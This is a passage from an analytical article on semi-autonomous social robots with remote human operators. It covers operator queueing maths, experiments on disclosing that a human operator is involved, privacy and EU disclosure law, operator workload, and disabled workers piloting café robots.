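| 5 | 96% | 32 min | 1 min 36 s |
| 6 | more than 100% | no limit | 2 min 19 s |

Takeovers at the aquarium also varied much less in length than either calculation assumes, with a standard deviation of 19.0 seconds. In the simple queue, accounting for this alone cuts the calculated wait by nearly half, to about 27 seconds with two booths and 2 minutes 22 seconds with four.

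Waits would also be longer because families tend to leave an aquarium in bursts and the operator needs time to switch booths. Ten more seconds per takeover would raise the average wait at four booths from 62 to 78 seconds in the calculation with a limited number of booths. In the simple queue, it would more than double the wait, to nine and a half minutes.

A wait of about a minute matters less if the robot can keep the person occupied. The aquarium robots had almost 100 seconds of further questions to ask if the operator was late, so most visitors at four booths might not notice that they were in a queue. But the longer the questions went on, the less natural visitors rated the presentation. A passenger who wants directions to the bus stop would probably leave rather than answer unrelated questions.

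The aquarium robots wait only a limited time for the operator. With more booths, the operator would miss takeovers when waits grew too long, and the service would gradually become autonomous during the busiest hours.

Sakai and colleagues suggest predicting the maximum number of booths with the Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers use to calculate how long callers will wait for a group of operators. With one operator, it gives the same results as the simple queue. It is mainly useful for larger teams, which can be more efficient. If two operators each look after four booths, the average wait in the simple queue is about four and a half minutes. If they share all eight booths, so that whoever is free takes the next call, the wait falls to just under two minutes. It is therefore more realistic for a few operators to handle hundreds of robots, as Shiomi and colleagues hoped for the station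 robot, than for one operator to handle dozens, provided that each robot rarely needs help.

### Five users at once

The same method tests the claim by Kawahara and colleagues that one person can serve five users if software handles 80% of each conversation. Five users then take up all of the operator's time, and in the simple queue the wait grows without limit.

A group of exactly five users does better than that. Suppose that takeovers last an average of one minute and the software runs for an average of four minutes between a takeover and the next call. Each user waits about 75 seconds for the operator, who is busy 80% of the time. Each user talks to the operator for 16% of the time instead of the intended 20%, because the waiting lengthens the conversation.

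With three users, the average wait falls to 28 seconds and the operator is busy 55% of the time. For five users to wait about that long, the software would have to handle 90% of each conversation, not 80%. If half a minute is the longest acceptable wait, the claim overstates how much help each user can need by a factor of about two.

Shorter takeovers greatly reduce waiting, even if they take up the same share of the conversation. If the operator stepped in six times as often for ten seconds at a time, the five users would wait about 12 seconds instead of 75. In the listening experiment by Kawai and colleagues, the operator's remarks lasted only about three seconds each, which seems ideal for sharing an operator. But that operator had been listening to the whole conversation and knew what to say. An operator who arrives from another user first has to catch up by reading or listening, which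 then takes longer than the remark itself.

### Parallel interviews, guidance and listening

The Kyoto group has kept to three users in the systems built since its first prototype. Job interviews suit a shared operator particularly well, because nobody has to wait. In the system of Kawai and colleagues, the animated characters can keep asking standard questions about motivation, strengths and weaknesses until the interviewer is free. Follow-up questions improve the interview, but it can continue without them.

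The interviewer depends on the software to decide whom to talk to, and the software makes many mistakes. Kawai and colleagues measured its performance with F1 scores, which penalize both missed items and false ones and reach 100% for a perfect system. The software scored 61.9% for extracting keywords. For rating answers, it scored 64.2% on appropriateness, 71.6% on concreteness and 76.0% on conciseness. Only 18 of the 508 answers in its training data had the lowest mark for appropriateness, so it had few examples of inappropriate answers to learn from.

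Such errors may do less damage in an interview than at a station, because the applicant can correct an interviewer who follows up on a misleading keyword. The more serious risk is unfairness in a real job interview, where an applicant with a wrongly low score might get no follow-up questions.

The 30 students in the pilot experiment were also more nervous with the interviewer than without (3.61 out of 5, compared with 3.29). This may be an advantage for interview practice. One student became very nervous when asked follow-up questions but liked the realism. Another complained that the autonomous version answered "I see" every time.

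The other Kyoto systems use the same arrangement for tasks in which users do have to wait. JST's *Progress Report* describes a system that gives explanations and guidance to three people in parallel, and the team ran a field trial of it at an aquarium for about a month. The report also describes a system for attentive listening with three people at once, which is the subject of *Simultaneous and Parallel Attentive Listening System by Semi-autonomous Dialugue Framework* (Kawai, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023).

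Mochizuki, Yamashita and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier work on operators with several conversations had covered guidance and casual chat. They built systems for sales and education, described in *Construction and Evaluation of Sales and Educational Dialogue Systems in Parallel Conversations*. A salesperson or teacher has to know what the user has already rejected or misunderstood, so an operator who takes over is likely to need longer to catch up, which would keep the other users waiting longer.

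The interview experiment and the aquarium trial both compare a shared operator with no operator, rather than with an operator who has a single user, so they can't show how much sharing an operator lowers quality. A business needs that comparison to decide whether to give an operator two robots or five. Researchers could easily run it by having the same operator use the same system with one, two, three and four users, and measuring the waits and ratings at each step.

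### A robot that helps the operator

At the aquarium, the operator's buttons made the assistant robot speak prepared lines, and the operator had to supply the words for anything else. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* describes a demonstration at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka in which a large language model wrote the helper robot's remarks instead. An operator talked with a visitor through one mobile robot while a second, autonomous robot stood beside it. They chatted for about five minutes on a topic such as the best animal to keep as a pet.

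The operator had three buttons for calling on the second robot to ask the visitor for more details, suggest something different, or support the operator. The language model then wrote a remark based on the conversation so far. In one example, the operator said that dogs were cute, and the visitor objected that they need a walk every day. The operator pressed the support button. The second robot waited for a suitable moment, drove towards the visitor, said that walks are good exercise and that a well-trained dog bonds with its owner, and went back to its place.

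The researchers argue that an operator would find it very difficult to control two robots fully in the same conversation. With the buttons, the operator decides only what kind of help to ask for, and the software chooses the words and timing. Operators also heard each speaker from the right direction through their headphones, and several said they could follow the conversation clearly despite the noise.

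The demonstration ran for six days in August 2025. It showed that the arrangement can work in a loud public place, but not that visitors or operators prefer it, because the researchers collected no data from visitors, for privacy reasons, and didn't count the conversations with these two robots. It also used one operator and two robots for one visitor, which adds labour instead of saving it.

A helper like this could save labour if it kept a visitor talking while the operator was busy elsewhere. The Expo robot couldn't do that, because it spoke only when the operator pressed a button and had no working microphone of its own. When some visitors spoke to it directly, it stayed silent, and the conversation stalled until the operator stepped in.

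## What people think when they know a human is involved

The Expo visitors who spoke to the helper robot evidently thought it could hear them. People also form beliefs about who is speaking through a robot, and these beliefs may change how they rate it, whatever the operator says. The students in the hybrid version of the listening experiment by Kawai and colleagues knew about the operator, while Shiomi and colleagues didn't tell visitors at the train station about theirs. To separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the operator, researchers have to keep the robot's behaviour the same and change only what they tell people about the robot.

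### Telling people about an operator

In *Interacting with a Human or a Humanoid Robot?* (2007), Yamaoka, Kanda and colleagues had 77 university students interact through movement with a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. Beforehand, 42 students were told in a video that an operator controlled the robot with a keyboard, and the other 35 were told that a program did. A program controlled it for both groups. The robot made eye contact, kept a steady distance, reached for the student's hand, and dodged when the student tried to touch it.

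After three minutes, the students filled in a questionnaire. The researchers then pretended that the next experiment was running late and suggested playing with the robot in the meantime. They used the extra time each student spent with it, up to 20 minutes, as a second measure of enjoyment. Finally, they asked each student to rate whether they had felt they were dealing with the robot itself (1) or with a human behind it (7).

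Fifty-four students (70%) answered 1 to 3, meaning they felt they were dealing with the robot. Their enjoyment and playing time didn't depend on which video they had seen. The other 23 enjoyed the robot less and stopped sooner if they had heard that it had an operator. Yamaoka and colleagues suggest that these students found an operated robot predictable but became curious about how an autonomous one worked.

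The video barely affected whom the students felt they were dealing with. Of those who had heard about an operator, 69% felt they were dealing with the robot, compared with 71% of those who had heard about a program. The students who felt a human presence didn't all mean an operator. Ten of them had seen the video about the program, and when the researchers asked who the human was, three said an operator, three said the programmer and four said someone else.

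The difference between the two groups of students is less certain than it looks, because the researchers grouped them by answers they gave after playing with the robot, and how much they enjoyed it may have affected those answers. The group of 23 also includes people who chose the midpoint of the scale, and it splits into only 13 who had heard about an operator and 10 who hadn't. Among the 54, the experiment had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference in enjoyment, so it could have missed a moderate effect, though a large effect on most people is unlikely.

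Yamaoka and colleagues expected different results from a robot that only talked. They cite an experiment by Yoshinobu Yamamoto and Yuichiro Anzai in which people played a word game on a computer. Those who thought they were playing against a human enjoyed it more and played longer. Attentive listening is also mostly verbal, so people might enjoy a listening robot more if they know about the operator.

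In a recent experiment, people's beliefs about whether a human controlled a robot affected how they behaved towards one another. For *Synchrony, Affect, and Perceived Autonomy in Virtual Robot-Facilitated Anxiety Support Groups*, Dust, Soleymani and colleagues (2026) held 18 online sessions with 96 participants. An operator controlled the on-screen robot that led every session, but the researchers told only nine groups that it was remotely operated. They told the other nine that it was autonomous. They measured how closely listeners' head movements matched the speaker's, since stronger matching of movements often accompanies better results in therapy led by humans.

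Head movements matched more strongly in the groups that believed the robot was autonomous, and people in more strongly matched pairs reported fewer negative feelings afterwards. But participants with more negative attitudes towards robots also matched one another more strongly, perhaps because people who expected little from the robot paid more attention to each other. The researchers also gave everyone in a session the same explanation, so the study compares nine groups with nine, and a few unusually close groups could affect the result considerably. The findings therefore don't establish that a support group works better if its members don't know about the operator.

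Research on other technologies suggests that people would prefer a human. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which people rated identical texts far more positively when they were labeled "Human" rather than "AI". *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance* (2015) cites several older studies in which users felt more confident with a robot if a human controlled it. Yamamoto and colleagues tested a household robot, and their results fit this pattern for security but not for affinity.

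Still, people may regard a human who works through a machine less favorably than one in the room. Choi and Kim studied employees who openly served customers through telepresence robots, which let a person see, hear and talk from elsewhere. Customers felt more distant from these employees and saw them as more machine-like.

### Customers who don't notice

In *Teleoperated Robot Acting Autonomous for Better Customer Satisfaction* (Baba et al., 2020), operators served real customers while pretending to be an autonomous robot. Many customers were particularly satisfied, and those who didn't realise a human was in control rated the service higher than those who did. The robots were teleoperated throughout, so customers had no switch between autonomous and human control to notice.

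Lower ratings from customers who noticed the operator are weak evidence that concealment improves the service, because nobody assigned customers at random to notice. Long pauses or an odd voice can both reveal an operator and make the conversation worse. Suppose that 30 of 100 customers have an awkward conversation and rate it 4 out of 7, while the other 70 have a good one and rate it 6. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second notice the operator, those who notice give an average rating of 4.6 and those who don't give 5.6. The averages differ by about one point, even though noticing had no effect on anyone's rating.

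Customers may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the conversation. A suspicious customer, for example, is more likely to guess that there is an operator and may be harder to please. To rule out such explanations, researchers would have to choose at random which customers to tell about the operator.

### What happens when a company tells its customers

In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment with a hybrid text chatbot on a telecommunications company's website. The chatbot introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot" and answered by itself when it identified the customer's request with more than 95% confidence. Otherwise, an employee approved its suggested reply, edited it or wrote a new one. Employees stepped in during 60.8% of chats.

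Over two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to one of four versions. In one, the greeting added that a human colleague would read and answer any message the chatbot couldn't. In another, customers received a notice each time an employee stepped in. A third version included both messages, and the fourth included neither.

| | No notice | Notice in greeting | Notice at each step-in | Both notices |
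|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per customer message | 7.1 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Employee replies per chat | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Employee response time per chat | 38 s | 53 s | 54 s | 63 s |

Customers who knew about the employees wrote longer and more natural sentences, which the chatbot found harder to interpret, so it passed more messages to employees. Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that disclosure raised the cost of human help by 38–70%. They found no difference in how fully customers' problems were solved. Customers who saw the notice in the greeting wrote slightly more negative messages and asked for an employee more often, although these requests were rare in every version.

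The averages support this explanation better for the greeting than for the notice given each time an employee stepped in. That notice increased employees' work just as much but barely changed the length of messages. Perhaps customers asked more questions once they knew a person was answering.

A follow-up experiment with 288 people on a simulated service helps explain the change in writing style. Participants who had seen a notice worried more about the impression they were making (3.5 to 3.7 out of 7, compared with 2.7 without one), even though no employee was involved. Most said they would want to know if a human was involved. Some said they would feel fooled and lose trust in the company if they found out later.

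This problem may be much smaller for a current robot. The 2019 chatbot matched messages to a list of known requests, whereas a language model has far less trouble with long, polite sentences. Robot users also speak instead of typing, so they are less likely to use bare keywords in the first place. But better software wouldn't stop people from asking for the human once they know there is one.

None of these experiments varied disclosure for a physical robot that switched between autonomy and a human operator. The closest evidence comes from a robot that didn't talk, an on-screen robot under constant human control, and a chatbot. These studies suggest that disclosure changes how people behave, but they give little reason to think it ruins the experience for most people.

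### The case against hiding the operator

People decide what to say partly by who they think is listening. A visitor who believes that only software can hear them may mention an illness or a debt that they would never mention to a stranger. Participants were more concerned about making a good impression when they believed a human was involved. Hiding the operator therefore takes away the visitor's chance to be more careful.

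The same finding also supports an argument for concealment. Gnewuch and colleagues cite research in which customers were comfortable asking a chatbot naive questions because they didn't feel judged. If an operator is discreet and helpful, a shy visitor might be better off not knowing. But the visitor's comfort would then depend on a false belief, which may not last. Miniota and colleagues found that an operator's own voice can make users suspect a human is involved. A company that wants to spare visitors embarrassment could let them choose a conversation without an operator.

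Hiding the operator can also make people trust the software too much. If a visitor asks the station robot a difficult question about a connection and the operator answers it well, the visitor will reasonably conclude that the robot understands difficult questions. The visitor may then rely on a wrong answer from the software after the operator hands back control. This problem is specific to hybrid control, because a fully teleoperated robot is consistently as good as its operator.

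Therapists and teachers who operate a robot often have to decide what to tell children about it. Mott (2024), in *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, points out that they have no guidelines for this. Some may tell a child that the robot is remote-controlled, while others may encourage the child to believe that it has feelings. Defenders of the second approach worry that honesty "breaks the magic" that makes the robot useful. But Mott notes that children are good at suspending disbelief in play, so they may enjoy and benefit from a robot even when they know an adult controls it. Researchers could easily test this, and until they do, preserving the magic is a weak reason to mislead a child about who is listening.

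### The unseen listener

Privacy would be a concern even if nobody held a false belief about the robot. An operator may see a visitor's face, hear a conversation with a companion, and recognise a neighbour. In one of Mott's experiments, many participants saw a robot as a possible surveillance tool even though the researchers had presented it as a teammate. *Is it always watching?* (2025), based on interviews with 19 people who used smart home devices and chatbots, found that privacy concerns varied widely with the situation. People may accept being observed by an operator at an information desk but not in a bedroom.

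Many people mind a stranger watching them more than they mind a computer processing their image, so the objection stands even though the robot's cameras and microphones would be there anyway. Software can, however, store and search a conversation far more thoroughly than an operator can remember it, which is a good argument for limiting recordings. An operator who listens constantly can time takeovers better than one who listens only when the software requests help, as at the station, but constant listening intrudes more on privacy.

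Information alone may not reassure people. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) compared four versions of a robot coach. Participants trusted a version with little information but some user control (average 4.46) more than one with a lot of information and no control (4.10). Neither version took the initiative, so initiative can't explain the difference. For hybrid control, this suggests that a button for refusing the operator may increase trust more than a longer notice would.

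### Whether a general notice is enough

Instead of marking each takeover, a company could put up a sign saying that staff may sometimes listen and speak through the robot. Visitors would then learn the most important fact before they speak, and the notice wouldn't interrupt the conversation. Telephone companies have long used similar notices about recorded calls, and Gnewuch and colleagues suggest the laws on call recording as a model.

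However, a general notice leaves people unsure what is happening at a given moment. Before their field experiment, the researchers showed 120 people videos of the four kinds of chat and asked how strongly they agreed that a human had been involved. The average rating was 1.5 out of 7 with no notice, 3.8 with the notice in the greeting, and 6.2 with the notice at the step-in. People who saw only the notice in the greeting knew that a human might take part but not whether one had. In a public place, many visitors will also walk past a sign without reading it.

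For directions to a bus stop, a general notice in the robot's spoken greeting seems enough, because the visitor has little reason to care who found the right exit. But in attentive listening, the user may be talking about a bereavement and may care a great deal whether a person has just heard it. A small light would show this without a spoken interruption. The Kyoto pilot did something similar by changing the picture on the user's screen. The light should come on when the operator starts listening, which may be well before the takeover.

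People can view a robot more favourably when it is open about needing help. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a street robot that showed passers-by when it was uncertain and let them help. Ten participants said this made them trust it more, and some liked that it still needed people. They were helping the robot themselves, though, and might feel differently about help from someone they couldn't see.

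### Laws that reveal the machine but not the human

A duty to disclose a machine protects people who might mistake software for a person, but under hybrid control people may mistake a person for software. The greeting from "Lisa, an automated chatbot" disclosed the software, but it gave customers a false impression whenever an employee wrote the reply.

Gnewuch and colleagues point out that California's law on bots doesn't regulate whether or when a company must disclose the humans working with its chatbot. They call for lawmakers to fill this gap, but warn that disclosure brings extra costs.

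Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The duty covers robots that talk autonomously, although a robot's appearance may make it obvious that people are dealing with AI. The article does not require anyone to tell people when a human has taken over.

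A duty to tell users that they are dealing with a machine would matter more for a robot that only appears to have an operator. *Teleoperated or autonomous?* proposes a very cheap way to make users feel that a remote operator is controlling an autonomous robot. A company that used this method with customers would be hiding what Article 50 is meant to make it disclose.

Data protection law comes closer to requiring disclosure of the operator. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that collects personal data must tell people who it is, why it wants their data, and who will receive it. Video and sound that can identify a visitor are personal data, so a robot that sends them to an operator generally needs a notice. The regulation requires this information when the data is collected, so the notice can be given at the start of the conversation. It doesn't specifically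 require an announcement at every takeover. A company that falsely advertised its robot as fully autonomous could also be breaking consumer protection law, which forbids misleading customers about what they are buying.

### Labels on robot videos

Buyers and the public often form their first impression of a robot from its maker's videos, which can easily leave out an operator. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked whether ten videos from six makers were labelled to show if the robot was autonomous or operated by a person, as of 28 October 2026. Three videos, all by Figure, labelled the robot as autonomous. One by AGIBOT was partly labelled. Five, by Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH, had no label, and the site couldn't check the last one, by 1X. It found no label showing when a person was steering. The robots in the unlabelled videos may well have been autonomous.

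An accurate label can still leave viewers confused about who is controlling a robot. According to Token Runner, 1X labelled two scenes in which its household robot NEO acted by itself, answering the door and putting away dishes. Viewers have to know that only the autonomous scenes are labelled to realise that an operator may control NEO in the others. When *The Wall Street Journal* tested NEO in October 2025, an operator with a virtual reality headset was controlling it from another room.

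According to 1X, a customer's NEO robot works by itself by default, and the owner can schedule a session with a company expert for a chore the robot doesn't know. The owner therefore knows when an operator will be involved and can decide not to book a session, but a guest who visits during one may not know about the operator.

A single label of "autonomous" or "operated" doesn't suit a robot that switches between the two. The company Figure gives more useful information about its tests in 30 homes that were new to its robot. It reports a 56% success rate and counts an attempt as a failure if a human has to step in for safety. For a social robot, the rule would also have to cover help with the conversation. A video of the station robot giving a visitor the right directions would be genuine, but viewers would also need to know that an operator had picked the directions from a menu.

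## The operators' work

An operator's work can range from long waits to constant listening. The operator at the train station controlled the robot for only about a quarter of the time, while the operator in Kawai and colleagues' listening experiment had to follow every conversation throughout.

Watching for something that seldom happens is tiring. Psychologists studying radar watches found in the 1940s that people start to miss rare signals within about half an hour. With an alarm like the one at the station, the operator doesn't have to keep watching, but each takeover starts suddenly.

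### How tired operators get

Very few studies of social robots measure operators' fatigue. Researchers who ask operators about their work mostly use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they did it. It measures how demanding a task felt, not how tired someone is after doing it all day.

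*From Canada to Japan* (2025), a test of teleoperation over 10,000 km, found a low overall workload. Mental demand rose by about 15% in the second session, and the researchers suggest from this that people might tire with longer use, but they didn't measure fatigue. Mental demand was the only rating that changed significantly (*p* = .037), which could easily happen by chance with so many ratings to compare.

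Takeuchi, Yamazaki and Yoshifuji (2020), in *Avatar Work*, asked operators how tired they were before and after work. Ten disabled people ran robots at a temporary café in Tokyo for ten days in late 2018, and the paper gives fatigue scores for the three who worked the longest hours. Their scores fell after work on 16 days and rose on three. The researchers conclude that two of the three were less tired after work. But when they discuss another operator, they treat a low fatigue score as the result of a tiring day, so it isn't clear whether the lower scores mean less fatigue or more. The three people with the longest hours may also have been those who found the work least tiring.

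None of these studies follows an operator through a full working day of hybrid control, with its waiting and interruptions. Employers have almost no evidence for deciding how long a shift should be or how often operators need a break.

### The same job through a robot and in person

In *Local vs. Avatar Robot*, Baba, Song and colleagues (2021) had ten temporary workers try to get lunchtime passers-by in a Tokyo office building to scan a code on a poster with their phones. The code led to a website that showed which of the building's restaurants had free tables. Each worker spent one hour standing beside the poster and one hour at a laptop on another floor, speaking to passers-by through a small robot.

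The workers teleoperated the robot with some help from software. They did all the talking, while the software made their voices sound robotic and added gestures to match certain words, such as a raised hand for "hello". The researchers gave the robot a name, an age and a home town, and told the workers to act as that character. The workers could still chat about themselves as long as nothing they said contradicted the character.

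| | Through the robot | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (out of 100) | 53.3 | 60.6 |
| Mental demand | 70.0 | 61.9 |
| Physical demand | 17.5 | 53.7 |
| Time pressure | 31.1 | 48.6 |
| Frustration | 40.2 | 54.2 |
| Passers-by who stopped | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| People who scanned the code after stopping | 14.7% | 52.1% |
| All passers-by who scanned the code | 0.84% | 1.40% |

The robot made the job significantly less demanding overall. The biggest difference was in physical demand, presumably because the workers could sit down. Average mental demand was higher with the robot, but not significantly. Baba and colleagues had expected distance from customers to make the work less stressful. Frustration scores were lower with the robot, but this difference was not quite significant either.

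The robot stopped three times as many people as a worker did, but a much smaller share of them scanned the code. The average share of all passers-by who scanned it was two-thirds higher when the workers were there in person. This difference was not significant, but with only ten workers, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

The workers in this experiment talked almost constantly for an hour and never had to wait for a call. The character is also harder to play under hybrid control. An operator who takes over has to continue in the manner the software has already set and avoid saying anything the software will contradict when it resumes control.

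Working from another room can also be lonely. *Influence of collaborative customer service by service robots and clerks* (2022) compares two bakeries with teleoperated robots. In one, the operators worked with the shop's clerks and could chat with them through the robot. These operators felt more motivated and had a stronger sense of belonging, and their workload was not significantly different. The study had only one shop of each kind, so the friendliness of the clerks could explain much of this, but employers can let operators talk to colleagues at little cost.

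### Rude users, unwanted touch and awkward questions

The church robot that a visitor called "a whore" ran autonomously, but under hybrid control an operator may hear such insults. Visitors who don't know about the operator have no reason to hold back, so a company that conceals its operators probably exposes them to more abuse.

People also touch robots in ways they wouldn't touch a stranger. Kimoto and Shiomi (2024), in *The experience of a tele-operated avatar being touched*, studied what this is like for the operator. Forty people talked to an experimenter through an animated character on a touchscreen, and the experimenter touched the character's face and shoulders while they spoke. In half the conversations, a visual effect marked each touch and the character automatically bent backwards.

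Operators felt significantly more discomfort when the character reacted to being touched (*p* = .002), although they had no stronger sense of being touched themselves. Designers add such reactions to make a character seem natural to the user. The station robot, for example, moved its eyes when someone touched it. Kimoto and Shiomi propose a system that limits touching by people the operator doesn't know. Their participants knew in advance that an experimenter might touch the character, so an unexpected touch from a hostile stranger could well be worse.

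Operators sometimes have to be unpleasant, for instance when they ask a personal question or turn down a complaint. One experiment tested whether a second robot could make this easier. Twenty-nine people aged 20 to 23 each had two conversations with an experimenter through a small robot that spoke their words in a raised voice. The participants had to follow a script with six questions, three of them rude, and press for a more truthful answer to one of the rude ones.

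In one of the two conversations, the operators could also make a second robot speak by choosing from lines that software suggested. If the operator asked how much money the other person had saved, the second robot could say "That is a rude question". About half of the participants had the second robot in their first conversation, and the others had it in their second.

The second robot improved operators' mood and reduced their guilt. The median score for bad mood was 10 with it and 15 without it. The average guilt score, on a scale from 10 to 56, was 34.7 with it and 37.5 without it. Both differences were significant, but the guilt difference is small, and the published statistics imply that it is based on only 24 of the 29 people. The conversations did not seem significantly less awkward or tense with the second robot.

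The researchers think operators felt less guilty because they could help the person they had just offended. The researchers suggest using a second robot when staff handle complaints, so that one robot can refuse a request while the other apologises. The experiment didn't test how a customer would react to this, because an experimenter answered the questions. A customer who found out that the same employee controlled both robots might feel mocked.

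### Coming to agree with the robot

Operating a robot may also change what the operator likes. In *Alignment of the attitude of teleoperators with that of a semi-autonomous android* (Kubota, Ogawa and colleagues, 2022), 45 people, mostly students, ranked ten paintings by Claude Monet. Each participant then watched on a monitor as the android ERICA talked to a man and recommended the painting that the participant had ranked sixth. The participants thought the man was another participant, but he was an experimenter whose side of the conversation was a recording.

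Fifteen participants held down a button to make ERICA smile whenever it spoke. Another 15 used the button to make its hand open and close slightly. The remaining 15 controlled nothing, and pressed the button only to record when ERICA was speaking. Software supplied the movements participants didn't control, so all three groups saw the same behaviour. The conversation lasted about six minutes, and participants held the button down for about half of it. At the end, the man bought a postcard of the painting.

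The participants then answered unrelated questions about art for 15 minutes and ranked the paintings again. The recommended painting rose by an average of 1.33 places among those who had controlled the smile and 1.53 among those who had controlled the hand, but fell by 0.07 among those who had only watched. Both groups of operators differed significantly from the watchers (*p* = .039 and .010, corrected for multiple comparisons), but not from each other.

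Kubota and colleagues explain this with self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their attitudes from their own actions. Someone who moves part of ERICA's body may come to regard the robot's praise of the painting as partly their own. The operators chose none of the words, and the hand movement was unrelated to the painting.

But the researchers also gave the groups different explanations. They told the operators that their movements could make the android more natural, and told the watchers that the data would be used for later development. The operators were therefore helping with a recommendation, and they saw it succeed. People may like a painting more because they helped to sell it, whether or not they felt any connection with the robot's body. The study could have tested this with a fourth group that helped in some other way, such as by adjusting the volume of ERICA's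 voice.

The participants also shared control with the software throughout, whereas the operator and the software take turns in most of the systems covered so far. An operator who takes over supplies the words, which might strengthen the effect, but someone who knows they are giving a sales pitch may be less likely to believe it. The experiment took each person less than about an hour, and nobody has tested whether months of recommending souvenirs would change an operator's tastes.

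Kubota and colleagues suggest that employers may have to warn operators about the effect and get their consent. They also suggest that it could benefit operators, who may feel better if their robot stays cheerful when people are rude to it. They haven't tested this, and an employer could easily use a cheerful robot as a substitute for protecting staff from abuse.

### Work for people who can't leave home

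For some people, operating a robot is the best job available. The temporary café that Takeuchi and colleagues studied led to a permanent one, which opened in Tokyo in June 2021. Barbareschi, Kawaguchi and colleagues report in *"I am both here and there"* (2023) that it employed 65 disabled people from different parts of Japan. These workers, whom the café calls pilots, work from home in shifts of one to four hours and control the robots with a mouse, a touchscreen or their eye movements. They greet customers, take orders and chat through robots 23 cm tall, and carry drinks to the tables with robots 120 cm tall.

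Barbareschi and colleagues interviewed six pilots, all of whom had struggled to find satisfactory work before. Four had done other kinds of remote work and disliked how solitary it was. Entertaining customers and the company of other staff were among the things they enjoyed most at the café.

The nine pilots who answered a survey after the 2018 trial were just as positive. Asked whether the work let them be of service to other people and society, they gave an average score of 4.7 out of 5. They rated how rewarding the work was at an average of at least 4, although one pilot gave it a 2.

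These robots have very little autonomy. The pilots do all the talking and choose gestures, such as a nod or a wave, from a short list. The larger robots can follow lines on the floor to a table that the pilot picks on a map. *Interaction in Remote Peddling Using Avatar Robot by People with Disabilities* (2022) describes a similar arrangement at the café, in which pilots drive a frozen-drinks machine around and offer customers a drink. The customer holds the cup while the pilot pours.

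The café is therefore evidence for teleoperation, but only partly for hybrid control. Software that drives the robot to the right table saves the pilots some tedious work, but if it also chatted with the customers, it would take away the part of the job the pilots like best.

Some pilots wanted to control more than one robot. They had noticed that staff in other cafés can stay with their customers from the door to the table, whereas each pilot was tied to one robot. They worked with researchers to develop a system that let a pilot open the controls of up to four robots at once, and tried it during a one-hour shift with 24 customers at six tables. Each pilot welcomed a group through one robot, assigned it a table through a second, took orders through a third and brought the drinks with a fourth.

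All six pilots found this mentally demanding. One said, "I could not just concentrate on talking to customers", because they had to keep checking on the robot with the drinks. Another was driving a robot to the kitchen when a customer waved at it, and couldn't reply without breaking off a conversation at the table. Still, the pilots thought the café could easily adopt the system, and they were proud of their skill. They were volunteers with six months to three years of experience, so new staff might find the work much harder.

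The pilots at the café each used several robots to serve a single table better. A shared operator instead divides their attention among several groups of strangers, so the café provides little evidence about how people would cope with that job.

Employees of Ory Laboratory, which makes the robots, co-wrote both papers, and a pilot co-wrote the second. These ties gave the researchers a good understanding of the work but may have made other pilots less willing to complain. Neither paper reports what the pilots earn.

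Even in a café full of seated customers, pilots spend much of their time doing something other than serving them. Takeuchi and colleagues timed one pilot with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, who spoke through a synthetic voice controlled by eye movements. On each of five days, the pilot spent between 17% and 33% of the working time serving customers. The pilot spent part of the remaining time moving the robot.

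Takeuchi and colleagues also describe a legal obstacle. In Japan at the time, severely disabled people received public money for constant care, but not for the hours when they were working. A pilot could therefore lose more in care funding than the job paid. The researchers were discussing the problem with local government. Without a solution, the people with the most to gain from this work might be unable to afford to do it.

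### A nursery school, a supermarket and an amusement park

Osaka University and the company CyberAgent tried teleoperated robots in three more places during the COVID-19 pandemic. JST's *Human beings can be free from limitations of their bodies and space* describes the results. Operators could "just talk" while software changed their voices and produced gestures to match the words. As at the café, the robots had almost no autonomy in conversation.

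At the nursery school, an elderly person greeted the children through a robot as they arrived, and an instructor who couldn't visit because of the restrictions read picture books to them. The children accepted the robot. At the supermarket, operators handed out recipe leaflets and promoted products. The share of customers who stopped rose by 139%, but they didn't buy more. At the amusement park, over 70% of visitors' ratings of the service were positive.

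JST warns that the trials didn't compare the robots with staff working in person, and that the results depend on the opinions of users and the businesses' employees. The trials do show that an older person can do useful work through a robot without much training, but they give little information about what the work was like.

One aim of the wider programme is for one person to operate more than ten robots by 2030, as quickly and accurately as they would operate a single robot. This doesn't fit easily with the aim of providing jobs, because a business with ten robots would need one operator instead of ten. However, cheaper operation might also lead businesses to use many more robots.

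### Hidden work and disappearing jobs

The main criticism of remote operation is that it hides the workers. When a visitor thinks the robot found the right answer, the manufacturer gets the credit for the operator's skill. The public also has less reason to ask what operators earn or how long their shifts are.

Delivery robots are a useful comparison because companies already run them commercially with remote staff. The robots barely talk to anyone, so their operators mostly deal with obstacles. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports figures from Woowa Brothers, a Korean company with more than 20 delivery robots in Seoul. One operator could oversee two or three robots when the service began in February 2025, and more than 20 by December 2026. By then, interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of their initial level.

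The headline overstates what the robots can do. The 99.2% is a share of the distance they travelled, according to Lee in the article and Edaily's *배민 로봇 딜리 상용화 2년, 배달 거리 늘고 시간 줄었다* (2026). On a two-kilometre trip, the other 0.8% is 16 metres, about the width of a large road, so a robot could need help with one crossing on every trip and still achieve 99.2%. Help given while a robot is standing still would hardly affect the figure.

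Coverage can also exaggerate how much operators do. According to the headline of Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, remote staff steer the Seoul robots through "every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel", but the article gives no figures to support this. Rojas also reports that the American company Serve Robotics has cut interventions by a third with new software. Without the number of interventions before the change, it is hard to tell how much work remains.

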